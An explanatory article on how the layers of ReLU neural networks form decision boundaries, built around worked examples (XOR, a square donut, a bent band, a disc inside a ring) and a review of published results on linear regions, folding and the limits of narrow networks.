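# How the layers of a deep neural network form decision boundaries, and what layer-by-layer pictures show about individual neurons

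## What a decision boundary is and what a single layer can do

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a pair of measurements, and returns a numerical score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Every possible input is a point in a space, and the points that receive the same prediction form regions. The decision boundary is the border where the prediction changes. A deep network computes its scores in stages called layers, using small computing units called neurons. Researchers often draw a picture for each layer to see how the boundary forms and what the neurons contribute to it.

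A classifier computes a score f_i(x) for each class i at input x and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0 and no third class scores higher. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that all receive the same prediction. One class can have several separate regions, a possibility that caused some confusion in the 1980s.

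### Neurons, layers and flat cuts

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a number called the bias. The result is the pre-activation, z = w·x + b, where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The usual choice today is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The inputs where it switches, those with z = 0, make up its neuron boundary.

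A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. In *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019) write the output of layer k as x_k = σ(W_k x_{k−1} + b_k), where x_{k−1} is the output of the previous layer, W_k the weights, b_k the biases, and σ the activation function, applied to each neuron separately. The layers between the input and the class scores are called hidden layers. The output layer produces the scores and usually has no ReLU.

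For a neuron in the first hidden layer, x is the raw input, and the boundary w·x + b = 0 is flat. If two points x and x′ both lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the bias and leaves w·(x − x′) = 0. Any step along the boundary is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector w. With two input dimensions, only one line through a given point is perpendicular to w, so the boundary is a line. With three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The ReLU doesn't change the boundary's shape. A neuron in a later layer receives outputs that already have kinks as functions of the raw input, so its boundary in input space can bend.

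Changing the bias slides the line without turning it, while changing the ratio of the weights turns it. *GINN* (Darlow and Storkey, 2018) shows both changes in a network that predicted whether a pixel was black or white from its two coordinates. The first-layer lines mostly slid early in training and didn't turn much until later.

Each neuron in the layer gives a line, and together the lines cut the input space into cells. The list of which neurons are on and which are off at a given input is its activation pattern. Robinson and colleagues work through a layer of three neurons with two inputs. Three neurons have eight on/off combinations, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven cells, so at least one pattern never occurs. In their example, it is the pattern with every neuron off. Inside a cell, each neuron's output is either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so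 the ReLU drops out of the formula and the layer reduces to one matrix with the rows of the inactive neurons set to zero.

Without activation functions, a network's layers would multiply out into a single matrix. The difference between two class scores would then be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the boundary between those classes would be flat no matter how many layers the network had. With two classes, such a network can classify every example correctly only if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a single flat cut divides them.

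### XOR in numbers

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard example of classes that no single straight cut can separate. Its inputs are the four corners of a square, with (0,0) and (1,1) in class 0 and (0,1) and (1,0) in class 1. Lippmann (1987), in *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets*, notes that Minsky and Papert used XOR to illustrate the weakness of the perceptron, an early single-layer classifier.

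Suppose some function g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive on class 1 and negative on class 0. Its values at the two class 1 corners add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which must be positive. Its values at the two class 0 corners add up to the same sum, which must be negative. This is a contradiction, so no line can separate the two classes.

Two hidden neurons are enough. Lecture slides by Kang give a solution with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂:

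| Input | Pre-activations | h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

To turn this into a classifier, we can use the output as the score of class 1 and give class 0 a constant score of ½. The output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. It is 0 up to s = 0, rises to 1 at s = 1, and then falls without limit, passing ½ at s = ½ and again at s = 1½. The decision boundary is therefore the pair of parallel lines s = ½ and s = 1½. Class 1 is the strip between them, and class 0 is the two separate regions on either side.

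Neither of those lines is a neuron boundary. The neurons switch at s = 0 and s = 1, where the prediction does not change. Each neuron changes the slope of the output, and the resulting slopes determine where the output crosses ½, which is where the decision boundary lies.

### Lippmann's account and its correction

Early discussions of what layers can do mostly concerned threshold units, which output 1 when the pre-activation is zero or more and 0 otherwise. In a widely read 1987 tutorial, Lippmann taught that one layer of these units gives a half-plane, two give a convex region (one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points), and three give any shape. He counted layers of neurons but not the inputs, so his "two layers" means one hidden layer. Funahashi calls the same network three-layer, and counting only hidden layers avoids this confusion.

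*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) restates the construction. Each neuron in the first hidden layer picks out a half-space. A neuron in the second hidden layer computes AND, so it turns on only where a particular set of those half-spaces overlap, and this overlap is always convex. The output neuron computes OR, joining the convex pieces into whatever shape the classes require.

Aarts, Zwietering and Wessels (1992) report in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons* that two hidden layers of threshold units can classify exactly any set with piecewise-linear borders. Adding more layers doesn't let the network form new shapes, though it might reduce the number of neurons needed.

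The middle step is wrong because the output neuron of a network with one hidden layer can compute AND but is not limited to it. Swapping the two classes already breaks the rule, since the outside of a square is not convex. A better example is the "square donut" that Reed and Marks draw with eight hidden units, which is a large square with a smaller square hole. Four threshold units test the sides of the large square and four test the sides of the small one. Each unit is on when the input is on the inner side of its line. One set of output weights that works is 2 for each of the outer four units and −1 for each of the inner four. In the hole, all eight units are on and the sum is 8 − 4 = 4. In the ring, all the outer units are on but only two or three of the inner ones are, so the sum is 5 or 6. Outside the large square, the sum never exceeds 4. A cut-off of 4.5 therefore selects the ring,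 which is not convex and separates the other class into two pieces.

Lippmann helped make the correction in *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, where he and Huang built by hand a one-hidden-layer network whose class A occupied two separate areas. They presented ten more complex regions of the same kind. Makhoul and colleagues also showed that disconnected regions are possible and explained how they form.

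Training a network to find such regions was harder. Huang and Lippmann needed more than 300,000 training trials before one network separated its two areas. They attribute this to each hidden neuron's line influencing an entire half-plane, so that a small error in slope that barely alters one area can eliminate another. A second hidden layer can remove that dependence, but in their simulations it made no significant difference to training time or error rate.

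With threshold units, two hidden layers can still produce some decision regions that one cannot. Cowan and Gibson (1990) constructed examples in *On the decision regions of multilayer perceptrons*. Aarts and colleagues prove a general condition that is related to XOR. Let class A be the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane. Crossing the vertical axis from left to right leads into class A above the origin and out of it below. At a typical point on that axis, only hidden neurons whose line is the axis itself can switch, and their combined effect on the output is the same jump everywhere along it. The jump would have to be positive on one side of the origin and negative on the other, so one hidden layer cannot produce this region.

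This limit does not apply to ReLU neurons, because their output varies across the space instead of jumping by a fixed amount. The expression |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is positive in those two quarters and negative in the other two. Four ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can compute it, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The neurons' own boundaries lie along the two diagonals, even though the decision boundary they produce is the two axes.

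People were still arguing about Lippmann's figure in 1990, when Patrick van der Smagt called it "rather misleading" on a Usenet newsgroup. Sietsma replied that the analysis was valid for step functions and had supplied a useful upper limit of two hidden layers before anyone had proved that one suffices. Sietsma was right about the upper limit but wrong about step functions, because the donut is a counterexample that uses only step functions.

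### What universal approximation guarantees

The proof Sietsma had in mind is one of a family of results called universal approximation theorems. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) considered networks with one hidden layer of neurons and a continuous sigmoidal activation, which tends to 0 for very negative pre-activations and to 1 for very positive ones. He proved that such networks can approximate any division of the unit cube into a finite number of classes, whatever their shapes, as long as each class has a well-defined volume. For any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this kind has an output within ε of the correct class number everywhere except on a set of volume less than ε.

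The exception is unavoidable because a continuous output must pass through intermediate values between one class number and another, which makes it wrong at some points near a border. For a single closed region, Cybenko also showed that any errors lie outside the region and less than ε from it.

The theorem extends to ReLU networks. The difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is 0 for negative z, then rises to 1 and stays there, so two ReLU neurons can replace one sigmoidal neuron. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) uses essentially this subtraction and cites a later result by Leshno that covers every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

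These results show only that a suitable network exists. Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", where each term is a hidden neuron. Some functions need fewer: Berzal describes a bound by Andrew Barron under which the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√H with H hidden neurons, provided the target function has limited high-frequency content. The approximation theorems do not show that training will find the right weights, or that a network fitted to a finite set of examples will be right about new ones. They are also not a reason to use only one layer, since several layers may approximate the same shape with far fewer neurons.

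### Three meanings of "the boundary at a layer"

Pictures of networks often have captions about the boundary "at" or "learned by" a layer. Either phrase can refer to any of three different objects, all of which are present in the XOR network.

A layer's neuron boundaries, drawn in input space, depend only on the weights and biases up to and including that layer. In the XOR network, they are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. Changing the output weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and 0 leaves both neuron boundaries in place but removes one of the two lines that make up the decision boundary.

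Another is the network's final decision boundary as it appears in the layer's activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of the layer's neurons. For XOR the axes are h₁ and h₂, and the boundary is the straight line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½. The four inputs map to three points, because (0,1) and (1,0) both go to h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0. The rest of the input plane maps to a bent path through those points. The path crosses the boundary twice, so the single line in activation space corresponds to two lines in the input plane. The boundary is straight in activation space because only a weighted sum follows the hidden layer, and it would generally be bent if more ReLU layers followed.

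The remaining object is the boundary of a linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains afterwards on the layer's activations to test whether the classes are linearly separable there. Because the probe is linear, its boundary is flat in activation space, whatever the later layers do. A probe on the XOR network could have the boundary h₁ − 3h₂ = ½, which classifies all four corners correctly. At the input (0.7, 0.7), the hidden outputs are 1.4 and 0.4. The network's output is 0.6, so it predicts class 1, but the probe's sum is 0.2, so it predicts class 0. A probe with a perfect score therefore shows that the classes are separable at that layer, but not where the network's own boundary lies.

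Many captions mix up the network's decision boundary with the lines of individual neurons. Darlow and Storkey describe their tool as an illustration of "decision boundaries for ReLU units", but its coloured lines mark where neurons switch on and off. Reed and Marks caption each dashed line around the donut as the decision boundary of a hidden unit. This is defensible because a threshold unit considered alone is a small classifier, but the network's prediction does not change across most of each line. Huang and Lippmann had already avoided this problem by drawing a trained network's decision boundary in thick solid lines and its hidden neurons in dashed lines. They note in the caption that only neurons with large weights to the output appear.

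## How later layers bend and combine the lines of earlier ones

Beyond the first hidden layer, neuron boundaries can bend, and the following network is small enough to work through the bends by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

- Layer 1: a₁ = max(0, x₁) and a₂ = max(0, x₂)
- Layer 2: b₁ = max(0, t − 1) and b₂ = max(0, t − 2), where t = a₁ + a₂
- Output: s = b₁ − 2b₂ − 0.5

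The network predicts class A where the score s is positive and class B where it is negative. The first layer is new, but the second layer and the output are the same as in the XOR network, with t − 1 in place of x₁ + x₂.

### One linear formula for each activation pattern

As with a single layer, fixing the activation pattern removes the ReLUs from the formula. The ReLU step in layer k becomes multiplication by a matrix D_k that has a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, use such matrices to write out the whole network. If β_k stands for the biases of layer k (b₁ and b₂ are neurons here), the pre-activations of layer l are

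z_l = W_l D_(l−1) W_(l−1) … D_1 W_1 x + c_l

The constant c_l collects the biases, with c_1 = β_1 and c_l = W_l D_(l−1) c_(l−1) + β_l for each later layer. The product in front of x is a single matrix whose rows are the effective weights of the neurons in layer l, which are the weights each neuron would need if it received the input directly. These weights stay the same as long as no neuron in an earlier layer switches.

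At the input (0.5, 1.2), t is 1.7, so a₁, a₂ and b₁ are on and b₂ is off. D_2 removes b₂, which leaves s = b₁ − 0.5 = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 = 0.2. The output's effective weights on x₁ and x₂ are both 1. At (−0.5, 1.7), t is again 1.7, but a₁ is off, so D_1 also removes x₁. The effective weights are then 0 and 1, and s = x₂ − 1.5. The score is still 0.2, but small changes in x₁ no longer affect it.

### Where a neuron boundary bends

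A second-layer neuron has constant effective weights inside each region that the first layer's lines cut out, so its boundary is straight there. Suppose it has a weight v on first-layer neuron i, which has weights w_i and bias β_i. When neuron i switches on, it adds v(w_i·x + β_i) to the second-layer neuron's pre-activation. This changes the effective weights by v·w_i, which changes the boundary's direction. The added term is zero on neuron i's own boundary, so the pieces of the second-layer neuron's boundary on either side meet there.

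The boundary of b₁ is the set where t = 1, and it has three pieces. Where both inputs are positive, it is the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Below the horizontal axis, a₂ is zero, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 1, running down from (1, 0). Left of the vertical axis, a₁ is zero, so the boundary is the line x₂ = 1, running left from (0, 1). The lower left quadrant has no piece because t is zero there. The boundary of b₂, where t = 2, has the same shape further out, with corners at (0, 2) and (2, 0).

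Each corner turns the line by 45 degrees, because the effective weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the weight from a₁ to b₁ were 3 instead of 1, the boundary would turn by about 72 degrees where it crosses the vertical axis, because the effective weights would change from (3, 1) to (0, 1) there. If that weight were zero, the boundary would not bend there.

This holds at any depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that the boundary does bend at every such crossing, for almost all networks whose activation regions each have their own linear formula. So if one of two boundaries bends where they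 cross, it belongs to the neuron in the later layer, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The size of a bend also determines the weight connecting the two neurons, but only up to scale, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) shows this layer by layer for a small network that separates a disc from the ring around it. The first panel contains only straight lines, one for each neuron whose boundary falls inside the window. The panels for the second and third hidden layers show the new boundaries in colour over grey copies of the earlier ones, and the coloured lines bend only where they meet grey lines. The last panel shows the decision boundary, where the output is zero.

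Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, count the pieces exactly for a network with one hidden layer that has as many neurons as inputs. With d inputs, the set where the output is zero has 2^d − 2^m flat pieces, apart from special choices of weights, where m is the number of output weights with the same sign as the output's bias. A second-layer neuron's pre-activation is the output of such a network, so the formula applies to b₁. Its weights are both positive and its bias is negative, so m is zero and the formula gives the three pieces above. If its weight on a₂ were −1, there would be two. A boundary with the maximum number of pieces always has a simple shape, because one side of it is convex, as the set where t is below 1 is here.

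### Closed loops and separate pieces

A bent boundary can close on itself, unlike a flat one, which extends to infinity. With two inputs and only two first-layer neurons, however, a boundary can't form a closed loop. The later neuron's pre-activation is constant in the quadrant where both first-layer neurons are off, so its boundary has no piece there to complete the loop.

Adding a third first-layer neuron, a₃ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), to t is enough to close the boundary. The set where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 is a hexagon around the origin, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Each corner lies on the boundary of a first-layer neuron. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a similar ring of six segments, produced by three neurons in the first layer and one in the second.

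The same limit on width applies to decision regions. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) give a new proof that if a network of any depth has two or more inputs and no hidden layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the set of inputs assigned to either class is empty or unbounded, and so is the decision boundary. The two-neuron layers of the worked network therefore cannot confine class A to a bounded area, whatever their weights.

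A neuron's boundary can also consist of separate pieces. In the XOR network, an additional neuron with pre-activation h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 would switch on at one line and off at another, parallel line, so its boundary would be both lines together. In a picture without colours or labels, a reader could easily mistake them for the boundaries of two neurons.

For some weights, the boundary is not a line. If b₁ had a bias of 0 instead of −1, its pre-activation would be zero across the whole lower left quadrant. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that almost all ReLU networks avoid degenerate cases of this kind, but hand-built examples with round numbers can easily have them.

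### The decision boundary of the worked network

The score depends on t in the same way as the XOR network's output depended on x₁ + x₂. It is −0.5 up to t = 1, rises to 0.5 at t = 2 and then falls without limit, so it is positive exactly when t lies between 1.5 and 2.5.

Class A is a bent band. One arm extends downward between x₁ = 1.5 and x₁ = 2.5, the middle runs diagonally across the upper right quadrant, and the other arm extends to the left between x₂ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2.5. Class B has two regions, one on each side of the band. The points (2, −3) and (−3, 2) are in class A, but the point halfway between them, (−0.5, −0.5), is in class B, so the band is not convex.

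Again, neither edge is a neuron boundary, since the four hidden neurons switch at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, t = 1 and t = 2. The boundary of b₂ runs down the middle of class A, where the score is highest. The first layer determines where the edges bend, and the second layer and the output weights determine their position.

The output is also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the decision boundary can bend for the same reason a neuron boundary can. To trace where its pieces come from, Vallin and colleagues work backwards from the output. They start with the flat cut where the output is zero and find, one layer at a time, all the points that the layer maps onto it. In the worked network, the cut is the line b₁ − 2b₂ = 0.5. The pairs of values that the second layer can produce meet this line at only two points, (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), which correspond to t = 1.5 and t = 2.5.

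In the plane of a₁ and a₂, these are two segments that end at the axes, because a ReLU output cannot be negative. The segment for t = 1.5 ends at a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0. Every input with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0 produces those values, so going back one more layer turns this end point into a ray. Vallin and colleagues find the same mechanism in deeper networks whose layers are as wide as the input. Going back through a layer adds pieces only where the cut reaches points with at least one ReLU output equal to zero. Elsewhere the layer only stretches, turns or shifts the cut.

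### Ten activation regions but seven linear regions

The first layer divides the plane into four quadrants. The lines t = 1 and t = 2 divide three of them into three parts each and don't cross the lower left one, which makes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 activation regions. The four neurons have 16 possible on/off combinations, so six never occur. Four of these would have b₂ on while b₁ is off, and the other two would have b₁ on while both first-layer neurons are off. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) contains a similar network, rotated by 45 degrees and with one second-layer neuron instead of two. Seven of that network's eight possible combinations occur.

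The score has the following formula in each activation region:

| Quadrant | t below 1 | t from 1 to 2 | t above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | −0.5 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | −0.5 | x₁ − 1.5 | 2.5 − x₁ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | −0.5 | x₂ − 1.5 | 2.5 − x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −0.5 | does not occur | does not occur |

The four activation regions in the column for t below 1 touch one another and share a formula, so they form a single linear region. The other six all have different formulas, which makes seven linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick note that the numbers of activation regions and linear regions can differ in this way when a whole layer is off, because earlier layers then cannot affect the output. Small changes to the weights leave both counts unchanged, so the difference does not depend on the example's round numbers. In most networks, though, Hanin and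 Rolnick expect the two counts to be very similar.

The merging also hides neurons from anyone who sees only the output. The score has a kink along the line x₁ = 0 above the point (0, 1) but not below it. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm for recovering a network from its outputs identifies a first-layer neuron by checking that kinks appear along the neuron's entire line, a test that a₁ would fail here.

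Published region counts need to be read with care because authors define a linear region differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that are not equivalent. For the worked network, the two definitions that depend on the network's neurons give 10 regions, and the four that depend only on the function it computes give 7. The definitions disagree more on a small network that the paper analyses, which has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition.

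The decision boundary of the worked network passes through the interior of six of the seven linear regions and never runs along an edge between two of them, so the regions do not show where the classes lie, however they are counted.

### Networks that fit the account exactly

Many standard components fit this description exactly. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a large matrix with repeated entries. Average pooling is also a matrix multiplication. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using a mean and a variance. After training, these are fixed, so they can be included in the weights and biases, as Lim and colleagues note. During training, they depend on the other examples in the batch, so the network is not a fixed function of a single input. A final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities,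 keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't move the decision boundary.

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) extend the account to max-pooling, leaky ReLU and residual networks. Max-pooling keeps the largest of several values, and since max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v), it behaves like a ReLU that switches where u = v. The border it adds belongs to a pair of neurons, so it does not appear in a picture that shows only where single neurons switch. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. For a block with one hidden ReLU layer, this creates no new borders. It only changes the block's factor in the product of matrices from W_2 D W_1 to I + W_2 D W_1, where I is the identity matrix. In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) therefore only had to update the formulas in their region-finding algorithm to cover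 such connections.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so the zeros on the diagonal of D become that slope. With a slope of 0.1 in the worked network, no layer shuts off completely. The network still has 10 activation regions, but each now has its own formula, and the rays of the bent lines tilt slightly.

### Networks that fit only approximately or not at all

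Smooth activation functions have no point at which a neuron switches. GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Using GELU for a₁ and a₂ in the worked network turns the bent line t = 1 into a curve with the same general shape but no straight pieces or corners. Its lower arm, which was the vertical ray x₁ = 1, now passes through x₁ ≈ 1.14 at x₂ = 0, moves out to 1.29 at x₂ = −1 and comes back to 1.15 at x₂ = −3.

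Sigmoid and tanh units are not piecewise linear either, and Balestriero and Baraniuk can include them only by approximation. In *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, Lezeau and Lotz (2026) study decision boundaries for these activations directly. These networks have no linear regions to count, so they bound the volume of the inputs within a given distance of the boundary.

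Attention generally keeps a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from being piecewise linear, even if every activation function is a ReLU. It replaces the vector at each position in a text with a weighted average of vectors from several positions. The weights come from a softmax over scores that depend on the input, so the network's effective weights change continuously as the input changes. The exception is a text with only one token (a word or part of a word). The softmax then has a single entry, which is always 1, and *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer with piecewise-linear activations is piecewise linear in this case.

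For longer texts, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) analyses a limiting case in which all the weight goes to the position with the highest score. If the vectors that determine the scores for the other positions stay fixed, the regions where a given position scores highest have flat sides. Ordinary softmax attention approaches this limit exponentially fast as the input moves away from the borders between those regions, so the approximation is worst near the borders, which are what a picture of the regions would show.

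Layer normalisation, also standard in transformers, resembles batch normalisation but computes its mean and standard deviation from the current input's activations. Let u be the activations after subtracting their mean, and r their standard deviation. A neuron with weights w and bias β that receives u/r has its boundary where w·u + βr = 0. Since r is a nonlinear function of u, this boundary is generally curved unless β is zero.

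One can still compute effective weights for a transformer at a single input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fixes the normalisation, activation and softmax terms at their values for a particular text. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the resulting matrices reproduced the output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models almost exactly. In a ReLU network, such a matrix stays correct until the input crosses the edge of its region, where a neuron switches on or off. In a transformer, the fixed terms generally change as soon as the input does, so the matrix is guaranteed to be correct only at the input used to compute it.

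## How folding the data lets one flat cut separate the classes

The previous section traced the worked network's decision boundary backwards from the output. Following the data forwards leads to the same boundary and shows why the network needs its earlier layers. The output layer computes a weighted sum, so it can only make a flat cut in the activation space of the last hidden layer. A network that classifies every example correctly must therefore have made the classes linearly separable by that layer, even if no flat cut could separate them in the input space.

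In the worked network, that activation space has the coordinates b₁ and b₂. Both depend only on t, so the whole input plane lands on a single bent path, as it did for XOR. Inputs with t up to 1 all land on (0, 0). As t goes from 1 to 2, the path runs along the horizontal axis to (1, 0). It then turns by 45 degrees and continues diagonally through (2, 1). The network's cut, b₁ − 2b₂ = 0.5, crosses the path once on each side of the turn, and class A is the part of the path between the two crossings.

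On a number line showing t, class A lies between 1.5 and 2.5, with class B on both sides. A flat cut through a straight line is a single point, which can't separate class A from class B on both sides, so the line has to turn. The neuron b₂ bends it at t = 2, in the middle of class A. Class A then forms a corner that one straight cut can separate from class B.

### The linear step positions the data and the ReLU bends it

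*Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) develops this picture into a general account of how networks make classes separable. It starts by splitting a layer into two steps, the weighted sums with biases and then the ReLU.

The first step can rotate, stretch or shear the data, or copy it into a space with more dimensions, but it can't make inseparable classes separable, because any flat cut after the step corresponds to a flat cut before it. A network without activation functions has only flat boundaries for the same reason.

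The ReLU has no adjustable parameters, so training can only control where the data lies when the ReLU acts on it. In the space of a layer's pre-activations, each neuron has a flat wall where its coordinate is zero, and the ReLU moves every point on the negative side straight onto that wall. Keup and Helias compare this to a hammer that makes a flat dent, with the linear step placing the workpiece on the anvil. If the data fills all the layer's dimensions, the hammer can only strike from outside, because pushing in one point also pushes in every point beyond it. When one class surrounds another, a blow that reaches the inner class also presses outer points into it.

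Flattening can still help in a limited way. If a wall passes through a corner in the border between two classes, flattening can shrink one side of the corner to a point and leave a straight border. The first layer of the worked network does this to the outer arms of class A's edges. According to Keup and Helias, this method works only if each corner turns by less than 90 degrees and the turns along a border add up to less than 180 degrees. The two 45-degree corners on each edge of class A meet both conditions, but a full circle does not, because its turns add up to 360 degrees.

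### Folding into unused dimensions

When a layer has more dimensions than the data occupies, a wall can meet the data at a slant, from a direction in which the data has no thickness. Points behind the wall then move sideways without landing on one another, and the sheet of data gets a crease where it meets the wall. Keup and Helias call this folding. It requires the angle between the neuron's weight vector and the space the data occupies to be strictly between 0 and 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, all the data has the same pre-activation, so no crease forms. At 0 degrees, the wall squashes points together as before.

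In the second layer of the worked network, the pre-activations (t − 1, t − 2) lie on a diagonal line in a plane, which leaves one dimension free. The angle for b₂ is 45 degrees.

The main example in Keup and Helias is a disc of one class inside a ring of the other, which they call the "2d-egg". A trained network with one hidden layer of three neurons classified all the inner points correctly and 96.8% of the outer ones. The following neurons, with 0.87 standing for √3/2, show how three can be enough:

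- h₁ = max(0, 1 + x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, 1 − 0.5x₁ + 0.87x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.87x₂)

The three pre-activations add up to 3 at every input, so before the ReLU the data is a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The neuron boundaries form a triangle around the disc of radius 1. Inside the triangle, every neuron is on, so the ReLU changes nothing and the sum stays at 3. Outside, the ReLU replaces at least one negative number with zero, which raises the sum. At (−3, 0), for example, the outputs are 0, 2.5 and 2.5, which add up to 5. The ReLU has folded up the parts of the sheet outside the triangle, and the flat cut h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 3.01 separates them from the inside, except for a thin strip just outside the triangle's edges.

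The example also shows why the network misclassifies some points in the outer class. The triangle's corners are at distance 2 from the centre, so a ring point at (1.8, 0) falls inside the triangle and gets the wrong class. More neurons would give a polygon with more sides, which would fit the circle more closely. For a ball inside a shell in N dimensions, N + 1 neurons can give a similar approximate solution.

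*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026) reviews a theorem by Thomas Cover that helps explain why extra dimensions are useful. There are 16 ways to divide the corners of a square between two classes, and a straight line can produce all of them except XOR and its reverse. If the four points did not share a plane, a flat cut in three dimensions could produce all 16. A linear step leaves the points in a common plane, however many dimensions the new space has, but folding the data can move them out of it.

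Keup and Helias describe folding as a one-to-one mapping, but this is true of the three-neuron example only where at most one neuron is off. Two neurons are off for the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 0.5), and both inputs map to (4, 0, 0). Beshkov's *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes one-to-one bending from gluing, where different inputs get identical outputs. A ReLU network can glue inputs by squashing a region into fewer dimensions, or by mapping two regions so that their images overlap. Beshkov trained networks with four hidden layers to classify points on nested spheres of alternating classes. In the network pictured layer by layer, overlaps appeared only in the last layer.

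The worked network has an overlap of this kind at its output. Inputs with t = 1.6 and t = 2.4 are at different points in the second layer, (0.6, 0) and (1.4, 0.4), but both get a score of 0.1. The crease brings class A to the outside, and its two halves merge only when the output layer computes the score.

### One cut through folded paper

Later layers fold a sheet that already has creases, and the number of creases can grow exponentially with depth. Keup and Helias compare the process to origami and to the fold-and-cut theorem, which Demaine and colleagues proved in 1998. According to the theorem, a sheet of paper with straight-sided shapes drawn on it can always be folded flat so that one straight cut separates the shapes from the rest. The network in the worked example does something similar with a line. It bends the line once and cuts it once, which leaves two cuts when the line is unfolded.

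Keup and Helias suggest that a version of the theorem for any number of dimensions might give another proof that ReLU networks can produce arbitrary piecewise-linear boundaries, but they leave the proof to future work. A paper-folding theorem would not carry over unchanged, because a network's linear steps stretch the data freely and paper can't stretch.

### What happens without spare dimensions

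For networks whose layers are no wider than the data, Keup and Helias found only one way to separate the disc from the ring. It takes seven layers of two neurons each, all with the same weights and biases. Each layer uses two boundaries that are not at right angles to slice a piece off the ring and push it aside, and the slices move around the disc from layer to layer. Since each layer can remove only one slice, the method gets much worse in three dimensions, where the slices would have to follow a spiral, as when peeling an orange.

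Even this solution can't enclose the disc completely, because a network whose hidden layers are no wider than its input can't have a bounded decision boundary, as the previous section explained. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) proves that such networks, whether ReLU or sigmoid, can't get arbitrarily close to a function if the set of inputs where the function takes some value has a bounded piece.

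The proof for ReLU replaces ReLU's flat part with a very slightly rising curve and adjusts the weights slightly so that every linear step is reversible. The hidden layers then map the input space one-to-one onto an open region of a space with the same number of dimensions. They can bend and stretch the input space, but they have no extra dimension to fold it into. The output layer's flat cut runs to the edge of this region, and approaching that edge means going to infinity in the input space, so the decision boundary can't close. The adjustments can be arbitrarily small, and Johnson proves that the boundary still can't close in the limit.

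Johnson also trained two networks on a disc and ring in TensorFlow Playground, a browser-based demonstration. The inner class's region narrowed to a neck but never closed in the network with six layers of two neurons each, whereas the boundary was a closed loop in the network with one layer of three neurons.

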